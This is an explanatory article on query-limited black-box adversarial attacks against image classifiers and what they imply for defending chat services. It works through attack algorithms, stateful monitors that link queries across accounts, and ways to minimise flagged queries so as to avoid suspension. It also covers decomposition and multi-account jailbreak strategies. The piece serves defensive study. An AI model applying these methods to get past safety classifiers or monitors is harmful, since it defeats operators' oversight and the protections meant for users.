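# Lessons from query-limited black-box attacks on image classifiers for defending conversational AI

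## How a model can be attacked through its queries alone

In a black-box attack on a machine learning model, the attacker can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Nearly every customer of a commercial AI service has this kind of access. An attacker can use each answer to choose the next query, and with enough queries may find an input that the model handles wrongly. Researchers developed such attacks first against image classifiers, mostly around 2017. People now search in a similar way for wording that gets past the safeguards of chat services.

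### Classifiers, scores and boundaries

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns a label f(x), such as "tiger cat". A color image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for models trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, therefore has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and a slightly altered image is a nearby point.

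Before returning a label for an image x, the classifier computes a confidence score F_c(x) for every label c it knows. The scores add up to one, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score, f(x). *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) measures an attack's progress by subtracting the original label's score from the highest score among the other labels. If the original label, "tiger cat", has a score of 0.7 and the next-highest score is 0.2, the result is −0.5. Once the result rises above zero, the label has changed, and the images for which it is exactly zero form the decision boundary.

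An adversarial example is an input just across that boundary from an ordinary one. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) gives the usual definition: an image x′ whose distance from a natural image x is less than some small ε, while f(x′) differs from f(x). The limit ε must be small enough that a person would still give both images the same label, which makes the classifier's new label a mistake. A common measure of distance is the largest change to any single input value; if values range from 0 to 1, ε = 0.05 means that no value changes by more than 0.05. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes a network that correctly recognizes a tiger cat but labels the same picture a bus after a slight change to the pixels. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do and targeted if the attacker wants a particular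 one, which is harder to achieve.

Researchers have not settled why such points lie so close to ordinary photographs, though image size seems to matter. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) reports that adversarial examples become steadily easier to craft as images get larger. In one comparison, the average squared change needed to alter the label fell about fifteenfold as resolution rose from 64 to 400. The paper leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or something particular to neural networks.

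### What each answer gives away

Someone who holds the weights can calculate the gradient, which shows how to change every input value at once so as to move the scores fastest. This is the white-box case. Without the weights, everything depends on what the service returns. A score-based attack uses the numerical confidences, though a service may show only a few of them. A decision-based attack, also called hard-label, gets the final decision and nothing else. That may be the top label out of a thousand, or a single bit: blocked or allowed. Brendel and colleagues considered the decision-based case the realistic one, since deployed systems rarely show their scores. (An attacker can also train a look-alike model, attack that at home and submit only the finished image. No amount of query-watching reveals the preparation.)

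An attacker usually needs more queries when each answer carries fewer bits. Suppose the attacker slightly changes one of the 150,528 values in the 224 by 224 image and queries the model again. If the service returns scores, the score for "tiger cat" might fall from 0.912 to 0.911, and the attacker learns that the change helps. Repeating this for every value, plus one query for the unaltered image, takes 150,529 queries and gives a full estimate of the local slope. If the service returns only the label, the answer will almost certainly still be "tiger cat", as the attacker could have predicted, so the attacker learns almost nothing. The label becomes informative only close to the decision boundary, where a small change can flip it, and reaching the boundary also takes queries.

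A score-based attacker needs only a very rough estimate of the gradient, which takes fewer queries than an accurate one. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) found that a single step fooled the classifier on more than 60 percent of images even when the direction of change was right for a randomly chosen 20 percent of input values and random for the rest.

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) showed that attacks are harder when the attacker has less information. They ran targeted attacks on one ImageNet classifier with ε = 0.05 and varied what the attacker could see.

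| What the attacker saw | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label alone | 90% | 2.7 million |

Hiding the scores raised the median number of queries more than two hundredfold. That ratio partly reflects the algorithms of the day, and *HopSkipJumpAttack* needed far fewer queries for label-only attacks a year later. The label-only row is also based on 100 images, while the others are based on 1,000. The number of queries depends on how many dimensions the attack must search as well as how many bits each answer reveals. *Spanning attack* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) confined existing attacks to a much smaller space of possible changes, built from fewer than a thousand unlabeled pictures, and typically cut the queries by more than half.

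Queries take money and time, so every attacker has a query budget, the number they can make before giving up. In 2018 the image service Clarifai charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries, so 2.7 million would cost about $6,500. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, so the same number would take 25 hours. Neither the price nor the wait would stop a determined attacker, but both would discourage someone who wanted to alter thousands of pictures.

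The same relation appears in language models. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) estimate the leak I, the number of bits that one reply reveals about what the attacker wants to learn. They state that an attacker who accepts a failure probability p needs at least log₂(1/p) / I queries. For p = 1 percent, log₂(1/p) is about 6.6 bits, so a leak of 0.01 bits per reply implies about 660 queries, and doubling the leak halves that number. The formula cannot be a strict minimum, because a reply that settled a yes-or-no question would carry one bit and end the search after one query, while the formula gives seven. The inverse proportion held up well in their experiments on seven models, at least for attacks that adjust to the replies. Attackers who saw only the answer text needed about a thousand queries. Adding the model's numerical scores for each piece of text cut this to about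 a hundred, and revealing its full written reasoning cut it to a few dozen.

### A chat service in the same terms

A chat service has more parts than an image classifier. The chat model writes the replies, and the operator may add safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen the chat model's inputs or outputs. The classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) checks the user's message, then checks the reply in small batches as the chat model produces it, each time taking the conversation into account. The service also has accounts, which link queries to customers and which the operator can suspend. When a customer is a business with many users, OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends sending a stable identifier for each user, so that OpenAI can block one user without blocking the whole business.

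A query may return ordinary text, a refusal or a block. The chat model writes a refusal as text, while a block comes from a safety classifier, which stops the exchange. Software can tell them apart because, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a block carries its own stop code and names the policy category, such as cyber harm. Such a block gives the user more than one bit of information, as does a refusal that includes a reason.

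The vocabulary of image attacks fits chat systems fairly well. The input x is the conversation so far, and a decision boundary separates what the safeguards let through from what they stop. But there is no ε, because an attacker's message doesn't have to resemble an innocent original and can use any wording. A jailbreak is an input that gets a chat system to give help it should refuse, so an attack that gets past the safeguards must also produce real help. Cunningham and colleagues counted a reply as harmful only if it met at least half as many points on a grading scheme as an unguarded model's reply. They worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests.

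An attacker can use many queries against a chat model in different ways. Someone may open a thousand new conversations and make a complete attempt in each, needing only one to succeed. This comes closest to the image attacks, and it leaves a trail of failures and near-repeats. A multi-turn attack instead spreads one attempt over several messages in a single conversation. If that attempt takes ten turns, it uses ten queries, and a classifier that reads the conversation can use all ten to detect it.

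A decomposition attack splits a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers. It may never trigger a refusal, and the service may have had no reason to withhold any single answer. The attacker can also spread the requests across several accounts, so that no one account's history contains the whole task. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks of all these kinds with the same budget of twelve calls per task, far fewer than the thousands of queries usual in attacks on image classifiers.

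### Defenses with and without a memory

A stateless defense judges each input alone, while a stateful defense also uses a record of earlier queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed a stateful defense for image classifiers because searching for an adversarial example involves sending long runs of nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. A defender may therefore be able to detect the search even without being able to recognize the finished adversarial image.

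*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) breaks stateful defenses into a store of past queries, a similarity measure and an action. When a new query is too similar to a stored one, called a collision, the defense rejects the query or bans the account. Some designs keep a separate store for each account, while others use one store for all accounts because one person can secretly run many of them (Sybil accounts).

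A chat classifier that reads a whole conversation is still stateless, because the conversation is a single input. A defense becomes stateful when it connects one conversation with another. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. Their standard monitor scores one conversation at a time, while their stateful monitor gathers evidence across accounts.

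Any of these defenses can miss an attack or flag a harmless query. The false positive rate is the share of harmless queries that a defense wrongly flags. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set their detector's rate to 0.1 percent, which means a thousand wrongly flagged queries in every million harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic, against 0.38 percent for its predecessor. The 0.05 percent includes any harmful requests the system caught, so the share of wrongful flags should be lower. Percentages from different papers are rarely comparable because researchers count different things. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, for example, count harmless conversations that lead to a refusal, and a long conversation gives a monitor many chances to make a mistake.

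The attack success rate is the share of attempted targets on which an attack succeeds within its query budget. The rate means little without the budget, because an attack that fails with a thousand queries may succeed with a million. A service could reduce the rate to zero by blocking every query, but its false positive rate would then be 100 percent. Real defenses block only some queries, and a stricter threshold generally lowers the attack success rate but blocks more customers.

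It is unclear how much of the research on image classifiers applies to chat, because its findings on feedback, budgets and memory come from attackers who make tiny numerical changes to a picture, and text can't be changed that way. It is also unclear whether defenses for chat will fail in the same way. Stateful defenses appeared to stop black-box attacks almost completely until Feng and colleagues built an adaptive attack, one designed with the defense in mind. Its best versions succeeded nearly every time against four stateful defenses, three made for image classifiers and one for a malware classifier. The attack used the detector's rejections as feedback, and a chat service that blocks a message gives feedback too.

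## Attacks that read confidence scores

In 2017, fooling a large image classifier through its confidence scores took hundreds of thousands of queries per image. By the end of 2019, it took a few hundred, and often far fewer. Attackers needed fewer queries because they had learned more about images and the networks that classify them, although the scores carried no more information than before.

### One input value at a time

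A gradient lists a slope for every input value. Without the weights, an attacker can measure one slope with two queries, raising the value slightly for one and lowering it slightly for the other. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built an attack on this measurement. The name stands for zeroth order optimization, which means minimizing a function by looking only at its values. The slope for input value i is approximately

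(f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i)) / 2h

Here f is the loss, which the attacker calculates from the scores and which falls as the attack gets closer to success. The term e_i changes only value i, and h is 0.0001. If the two queries give losses of 2.0001 and 1.9999, the slope is 0.0002 / 0.0002 = 1, so the attacker should lower that value.

ZOO's main target was Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 input values. Estimating a full gradient at two queries per value takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. ZOO instead estimated the slope for 128 values at a time, adjusted those values, and moved on to others. It also searched for a coarse pattern of only 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, which it enlarged to cover the image. With a limit of 1,500 rounds, the attack made at most 192,000 slope estimates per image, or about 384,000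 queries. It changed the label on 88.9 percent of 150 images.

Targeted attacks need many more queries. Chen and colleagues picked a photograph of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed and tried to make the network classify it as a grand piano, a label with an initial score of 0.0006 percent. They succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries.

### All the values at once

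In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas and colleagues defined a query-limited setting, in which the attacker sees all the scores but must produce a targeted adversarial example within L queries. They estimated the gradient with natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of methods for optimizing a function without derivatives. Each query changes every input value at random, so it measures the slope along a random direction in the space of images.

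To make one estimate, the attacker draws a noise vector u_i, which holds one random number from a bell curve for every input value. The attacker multiplies it by a small σ, adds it to the image x and queries the result. After n such queries, the estimate is

gradient ≈ (1 / σn) × the sum of F(x + σu_i) · u_i

where F is the quantity the attacker wants to change, here the target label's score. Noise that happens to raise the score gets a larger weight in the sum, so the sum leans uphill. Ilyas and colleagues drew the noise in opposite pairs, u and −u, which makes the estimate less erratic. The difference between the two scores in a pair is roughly 2σ times the slope along u. Multiplying that slope by u and averaging over many random directions gives back the gradient, because the contributions from unrelated input values cancel.

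Suppose the attacker wants the label "dog", which now has a score of 0.0200, and uses 50 queries for each estimate. The first pair of queries returns 0.0203 and 0.0197, so the attacker adds 0.0006 × u₁ to the sum. The second pair returns 0.0199 and 0.0201, so the attacker adds −0.0002 × u₂, which moves the sum away from u₂. After 25 pairs, the attacker divides the sum by σn and takes a step. The step uses only the sign of each entry to move every input value up or down by 0.01. The attacker then clips any value more than ε = 0.05 from the original image back to that limit. Two hundred steps take 200 × 50 = 10,000 queries. In general, L queries at N per estimate allow L/N steps.

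Fifty queries measure slopes along only 25 directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions. The resulting estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, with a cosine of about √(25 / 268,203), or 0.01, between them. The attack can still work because the small correct part of each step adds up over hundreds of steps, while much of the random remainder cancels out.

Ilyas and colleagues used σ = 0.001 and 50 queries per estimate, so their median of 11,550 queries amounts to 231 steps. They stopped a run only at a very high limit, such as a million queries, so their 99.2 percent success rate does not apply to an attacker limited to 10,000. They estimated that their attack needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimates, but they did not compare it directly with ZOO because ZOO measures the size of a change differently.

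In the second setting, the attacker sees only the top few labels and their scores. If the attack started from the skiers' photograph, "dog" might not be on the list, and the attacker would have no score to raise. The attack therefore starts from a photograph of a dog and changes it in small stages to look more like the skiers' photograph, using NES steps to keep "dog" on the list. When the service showed only the top label and its score, this took about four times as many queries as the query-limited attack. The third setting, which shows only labels, required far more queries still.

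Ilyas and colleagues also ran the second attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that sorted pictures into several thousand categories. The service published no full list of its labels, and it returned a varying number of them with scores that did not add up to one. The attack produced a picture that looks like the skiers but that the service labeled "dog" with a score of 91 percent. The paper shows only this example, with ε doubled to 0.1. The example establishes that a targeted attack on a commercial classifier was possible, but the paper does not report how many queries it took.

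### Savings from structure

Later the same year, *Prior Convictions*, by Ilyas and colleagues, proved that the NES estimate is nearly equivalent to least squares when queries are far fewer than input values. Least squares is a standard statistical method that is optimal if the gradient could be any vector, so to improve on NES, an attacker has to know something about the gradient before sending a query.

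The Bandits attack uses two regularities in a classifier's gradients. Gradients at successive steps of an attack point in nearly the same direction (their cosine similarity is about 0.9), so the last estimate is a good first guess at the next. Neighboring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so one number can stand for a whole tile of pixels. Bandits keeps a running estimate of the gradient and corrects it with two queries at each step. (It is named after bandit problems, in which a player learns the payoff only of the action chosen.) On Inception-v3, with a cap of 10,000 queries and any wrong label counting as success, NES failed on 22.2 percent of images and Bandits on 4.6 percent. On the images where NES succeeded, it averaged 1,735 queries and Bandits averaged 703.

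*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, an attack that doesn't estimate the gradient. SimBA picks a direction at random, adds a small step and checks whether the correct label's score falls. If it doesn't, SimBA tries subtracting the step, and if that fails too, it drops the direction. A direction can be a single color value of one pixel or a smooth wave across the whole picture. Choosing directions carefully matters little because most of them work. Guo and colleagues found that 73 percent of single-pixel directions and 98 percent of smooth waves lowered the score one way or the other.

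SimBA never reuses a direction, and its directions are all at right angles to one another, so steps can't undo one another. This also limits the total change. After T steps of size s, the Euclidean distance from the original (the square root of the summed squared changes) is at most s√T, so 400 steps at the paper's step size of 0.2 move the image by at most 4. On ResNet-50, another standard ImageNet network, SimBA averaged 1,665 queries and its smooth-wave version 1,283, each with a success rate of about 98 percent. SimBA's saving over the NES attack was smaller for targeted attacks, where SimBA averaged 7,899 queries and NES 20,614.

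Guo and colleagues also tried SimBA on Google Cloud Vision, this time using 50 images and counting the calls. The attack only had to remove the service's top three labels, which is easier than getting skiers labeled as a dog. It succeeded on 70 percent of the images within 5,000 calls, which would have cost $7.50 per image at the time.

### Why Square Attack needs no gradient

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) cut the number of queries further with random search, a method that dates from 1963. The attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers a color by the full ε. It then picks a square at a random position, shifts each color in the square by either +ε or −ε from its value in the original image, and queries the result. The attack keeps the square if the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong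 label has shrunk, and otherwise discards it and tries another. The first squares cover 5 percent of the image, or about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224-by-224 image, and later squares get smaller on a fixed schedule.

Square Attack uses each score only to decide whether the new image is better than the best one so far, so it doesn't need a gradient. This helps against some defenses. A gradient estimate compares scores at points very close together, and if a network's scores are flat or jagged at that scale, the estimate is useless even if a larger change would fool the network. Square Attack makes large changes from the start. On one classifier of handwritten digits, a white-box gradient attack with 100 restarts left 36.0 percent of images correctly labeled, while a single run of Square Attack left 2.4 percent.

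Trial and error would be slow if the changes were poorly chosen. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because most image networks of the time were convolutional, meaning that their first layer slides small square filters across the picture. For a given number of changed pixels, a square contains the most complete filter positions, so it can disturb the filters most. On ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05, changing scattered pixels with random signs took 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into squares cut this to 153, and giving each color a single shift across the square cut it to 73. On VGG-16, an older network, the median attack took one query, so the stripes alone were usually enough.

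The results on Inception-v3 show how far the number of queries needed for untargeted attacks fell. The ZOO row comes from Chen and colleagues, the next two from *Prior Convictions*, and the last two from Andriushchenko and colleagues.

| Attack | What it relied on | Average queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO (2017) | Coarse patterns can fool the network | Up to 384,000 | 88.9% |
| NES (2018) | A very rough gradient is enough | 1,735 | 77.8% |
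| Bandits (2018) | Slopes persist over time and between neighbors | 1,117 | 95.4% |
| SimBA, smooth waves (2019) | Nearly any smooth direction helps | 651 | 64.5% |
| Square Attack (2019) | Filters react strongly to solid squares | 197 | 99.7% |

ZOO and SimBA measure the change to an image by Euclidean distance, while the other rows limit the largest change to any pixel value, so the table shows only roughly how far query counts fell. The averages also leave out failed attacks, so an attack that succeeds only on easy images gets a low average. For example, when Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack under SimBA's Euclidean limit, it averaged more queries than SimBA (1,100 against 651), but on the images that every attack in the comparison solved, it averaged fewer (352 against 647).

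A cap of 10,000 queries per customer would have stopped ZOO in 2017 and more than half of the targeted NES attacks in 2018, but hardly any of the untargeted Square Attacks in 2019.

### What recent benchmarks report

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) reports that Square Attack had a 99.6 percent success rate on Inception-v3 with an average of 221 queries, close to the original 197. The paper's new attack needs fewer queries on the hardest images but more on average.

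The older attacks have fared worse. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) tested three attacks on five networks with 10,000 queries per image, and reported success rates of 96 percent for Square Attack, 67 percent for SimBA and 37 percent for Bandits. On ResNet-50, Bandits succeeded on only 25 percent of images, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues had measured 98.6 percent. Such a wide gap is probably due more to tuning and the permitted size of the change to the image than to the attack itself, and it is a reason to distrust any single query count.

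Attackers can save more queries by preparing on a look-alike model. In a survey of published results, *Back in Black* (2021) lists an average of 73 queries for Square Attack and 27 for TREMBA, which uses such a model. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query-based attacks and ranked Square Attack first among random-search attacks. The best score-based attack overall was MCG, which also uses look-alike models.

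The evidence on newer networks is mixed. Zheng and colleagues found that ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, resisted query-based attacks better than ResNet-50, but in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Square Attack succeeded on every ViT-B/16 image and only 81 percent of the ResNet-50 ones. Square Attack's opening stripes do seem to work less well on transformers. In the 2026 test that reproduced its Inception-v3 result, the median was 31 queries on Inception-v3 and 102 on ViT-B/16, although the average was slightly lower on ViT-B/16. Training a network to resist adversarial examples may matter more than its design. In *RobustBlack* (2024), black-box attacks fooled a ResNet-50 trained for robustness only about 1 to 4 percent of the time, though most of these attacks were prepared on other models rather than by querying the target.

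### What appears in the log

All of these attacks leave many nearly identical images in a service's log. An NES run sends 50 copies of a picture, each typically altered by 0.001 per input value, then changes the picture itself by at most 0.01 per value and sends 50 more. After 200 steps, the log holds 10,000 images, all within about 0.05 of the same original. In the single-pixel version of SimBA, each query differs from the current picture in one color value of one pixel. In Square Attack, after the first 50 queries, almost 99 percent of the pixels in each new image match an image the service has already received.

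*Blacklight* (2020), which proposes a detector for such traffic, states that even the most efficient attacks send thousands of queries for one adversarial example. That figure was already too high for Square Attack on most images. The paper also observes that nearly all the queries are small variations on one harmless picture. This is true even of a run of 200 queries. The attack that starts from a photograph of a dog is a partial exception, since its early queries look nothing like the skiers. They do look like one another, though, and in a log of that run a dog would turn into a group of skiers over tens of thousands of nearly identical frames.

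## Attacks that see only the label, and the price of being flagged

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses only the classifier's labels. Because small changes to a photograph almost never flip its label, the attack starts from an image that already has a wrong label and gradually makes it look like the original photograph. It took over a million queries, and later attacks brought the number down to a few hundred. A website that uses a classifier to block forbidden pictures can withhold the classifier's scores and also penalize people whose pictures are caught. Label-only attacks submit many pictures that the classifier catches.

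### Walking along the boundary

An untargeted attack starts from random noise, which is redrawn if the classifier gives it the original image's label. A targeted attack starts from any photograph that the classifier puts in the target class. In one of Brendel and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a Dalmatian slowly turns into a picture of a tiger cat, while the network keeps labeling it a Dalmatian.

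Each step has a sideways part and a forward part. The attack first adds random noise, scaled to a fraction δ of the current distance to the original, and adjusts the result to keep that distance the same. If the label is still wrong, the attack moves the image toward the original by a fraction ε of the distance and queries again. At distance 50, with δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the image moves 5 sideways and then 0.5 forward. If either query returns the original label, the attack discards the move and draws new noise.

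The attack also uses the answers to set its step sizes. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways moves should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the boundary is curving away and the attack reduces δ; otherwise it increases δ. It adjusts ε in a similar way. Close to the original image, only very small forward steps succeed, and the attack ends when ε is close to zero.

On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack used an average of 1.2 million queries per image to produce final images about as close to the originals as those from the best white-box attacks of the time. An attacker who only wants the change to be hard to see can stop much earlier. After about 10,000 queries, the Dalmatian looked like a cat to a person, with no trace of the dog. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) attributes the high count to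 nearly random sampling that ignores what earlier queries revealed.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one that identified brands and one that identified celebrities. Clarifai returned scores, but the researchers gave the attack only the top name. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly visible noise. The attack also worked against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100 percent to 0.5 percent. Distillation flattened the gradients without moving the decision boundary very far, so an attack that never used gradients needed only slightly larger changes to the images.

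### HopSkipJump, step by step

The Boundary Attack uses rejected moves only to tune its step sizes, while HopSkipJump, by Chen and colleagues, uses them as evidence about the direction of the boundary. HopSkipJump repeats three steps.

The first step is a binary search. The attack has one image with a wrong label and the original with the right one, so the boundary lies on the line between them. It queries the image halfway along. If that image has a wrong label, the boundary must be in the half nearer the original, and if not, in the other half. Each query halves the uncertainty, so ten queries reduce it by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, from 50 to about 0.05 if the two images start 50 apart. HopSkipJump repeats this until the uncertainty is tiny, which takes about 26 queries for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, then continues from the end of the remaining segment that has the wrong label.

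The second step estimates which way the boundary faces. The attack adds small random changes to the boundary image x and records each answer as φ = +1 if the label is wrong (a success for the attacker) or −1 if it is the original. The estimate is

direction ≈ (1 / B) × the sum of φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

where B is the number of queries, u_b is a random direction of length one and δ is now a very small distance. This is the NES sum with the scores replaced by single bits. Directions that lead into the wrong-label region enter the sum as they are, and the others enter reversed, so the sum leans toward that region. The binary search has to come first because the answers differ only near the boundary.

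Even after the search, the image lies slightly to one side of the boundary, so the answers are not evenly split. HopSkipJump corrects for this by subtracting the average answer from each one. If 60 of 100 answers are +1 and 40 are −1, the average is 0.2, so each +1 gets a weight of 0.8 and each −1 gets a weight of −1.2. The attack uses 100√t queries for the estimate in round t, which is 100 in round 1 and 200 in round 4.

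The third step moves the image in the estimated direction, deeper into the wrong-label region. In round t, the attack first tries a step equal to the distance to the original image divided by √t. If the classifier returns the original label, the attack halves the step until the label is wrong. The step can take the image farther from the original, but the next binary search usually finds a boundary point closer to the original than the last one. A thousand queries are enough for about five rounds.

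Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50. The table gives the median Euclidean distance from the original. At a distance of 10, each color value typically changes by six or seven brightness levels out of 255.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
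| 1,000 | 36.9 | 9.8 | 87.5 | 72.0 |
| 5,000 | 32.0 | 2.3 | 82.9 | 38.8 |
| 20,000 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 40.9 | 11.0 |

Targeted attacks still required many more queries. In a version of HopSkipJump that limits the largest change to any input value, the median untargeted attack had reduced that change to 0.057 after 1,000 queries, close to the ε = 0.05 that Ilyas and colleagues had used. The median targeted attack was still at 0.091 after 20,000 queries.

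The main ideas were older than the research on adversarial examples. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) traces binary search to a boundary, and gradient estimates made there, to work begun in 1997 on removing digital watermarks. The attacker in that work had a sealed detector whose only output was whether an image carried the watermark. *SurFree* also describes HopSkipJump as very similar to a watermark attack from 2006.

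### Cheaper directions

HopSkipJump spends most of its queries on estimating the gradient's direction, and its estimates are poor. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) shows that the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.8 × √(B / m), where B is the number of queries and m is the number of dimensions. With 100 queries and 150,528 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.02. QEBA keeps the rest of HopSkipJump but draws its random changes from only 9,408 dimensions, for example by enlarging a small noise pattern to cover the picture. Like the tiles in Bandits, these smooth patterns capture a large part of the gradient. If they capture half of its length, the cosine doubles, because searching 16 times fewer dimensions multiplies it by √16 = 4 and losing half of the length halves it.

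Li and colleagues tested targeted attacks on 50 pairs of ImageNet photographs. They counted a run as successful if the average squared change fell to 0.001, equivalent to a distance of about 12. Within 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 16 percent of the pairs and QEBA on 40 percent. Within 20,000 queries, the rates were 84 and 98 percent.

SurFree uses no queries to estimate gradients. It picks a random direction at right angles to the line from the original to the current image, then rotates the image around the original in that direction by an angle θ while shortening the distance between them from d to d × cos θ. If the boundary is flat, this combination of angle and distance is the most likely to keep the wrong label. SurFree first tries 30 degrees one way and then the other, followed by 20 and 10 degrees. If one of these works, it uses a binary search to look for the best angle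 nearby. If none works, it drops the direction. A successful rotation of 20 degrees brings the image 6 percent closer to the original.

Maho and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, using 350 photographs. These are the shares of images that each attack brought within a distance of 10.

| Queries allowed | HopSkipJump | QEBA | SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|
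| 500 | 13% | 32% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 46% | 57% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 69% | 73% |

With larger query budgets, estimating gradients is worth the queries it uses. QEBA overtook SurFree at about 3,750 queries, and after 10,000 its average distance was 2.1, compared with SurFree's 2.7. HopSkipJump did worse here than in its own paper, where about half of the images were within a distance of 10 after 1,000 queries, but the two tests used different networks, photographs and starting images.

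RayS, by Jinghui Chen and Quanquan Gu (2020), needs even fewer queries because it searches a simpler set of images. It changes every input value by the same amount r, some up and some down, so it has to find only the signs and the smallest r that works. It flips the signs in a block of the image and uses one query to check whether the result still fools the classifier at the current r. If it does, a binary search finds the new, smaller r. The blocks shrink as the attack proceeds. In a later test on ResNet-50, RayS reached r = 8/255, or about 0.03, with a median of 328 queries, while HopSkipJump needed 3,591. A label-only attack could therefore succeed with a few hundred queries, as score-based attacks did, so hiding the scores had become a weak defense against untargeted attacks.

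More recent work tries to start from a better guess. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gets its starting guess from look-alike models and reports using fewer queries than 11 earlier methods. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes a starting pattern from the frequencies in the photograph before sending any query, and focuses particularly on attacks limited to fewer than 100 queries.

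### What a flag costs

All these counts give every query the same weight. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is wrong for the systems that attackers have most reason to fool. Suppose a social network uses a classifier to catch nudity. Uploading a holiday picture has almost no consequence for the user, but a picture that the classifier catches counts as a violation, and the network suspends the account after several of these.

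They call a query flagged if the classifier puts it in a forbidden class, whatever the picture really shows. A puppy that the classifier mistakes for nudity is therefore a flagged query, while a successful adversarial example is not. The cost of an attack is then

cost = (price per query × queries) + (price per flag × flags)

where the number of queries includes the flagged ones. The same sum applies to a chat service that suspends accounts after too many blocked messages.

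Suppose attack A makes 1,000 queries and the classifier flags 500 of them, while attack B makes 20,000 queries and gets 100 flags. Each query costs a tenth of a cent. A new account costs $10, and the service closes each account after ten flags, so each flag costs the attacker $1. Attack A then costs $501 ($1 for queries and $500 for flags), and attack B costs $120 ($20 for queries and $100 for flags). A costs about four times as much as B, even though it makes a twentieth of the queries. B makes 19,000 more queries than A but gets 400 fewer flags, so it is cheaper whenever the price of a flag is more than 19,000 / 400 = 47.5 times the price of a query.

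Debenedetti and colleagues counted flags for the standard attacks on ResNet-50. ImageNet has no forbidden classes, so they treated the photograph's original label as the forbidden one. The classifier flagged at least half of the queries in every attack, and 84 percent in the Boundary Attack. The rates are high because binary searches and estimates from answers of +1 and −1 both send about half of their queries to the forbidden side of the boundary. Score-based attacks are flagged even more often, because they usually start from the forbidden picture and stay on its side until they succeed.

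### Trading flags for queries

To reduce the number of flags, Debenedetti and colleagues borrowed a strategy from a puzzle about dropping eggs. An egg dropped from a building breaks if it falls from above some unknown floor. With only one egg, the way to find that floor is to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time until the egg breaks. In the attack, the floors are small steps from an image that passes the classifier toward the forbidden original, and a broken egg is a flag. The attacker takes one step at a time and stops at the first flag.

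With two eggs, you can drop the first at intervals of √N floors until it breaks, then use the second to search the last interval floor by floor. Binary search narrows the range a thousandfold in ten queries, and the choices for achieving the same narrowing are as follows.

| Search | Queries | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 10 | About 5 |
| Two-stage line search | Up to about 63 | 2 |
| Full line search | Up to 1,000 | 1 |

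All three searches provide the same ten bits of information, so a binary search yields about two bits per flag and the full line search yields ten.

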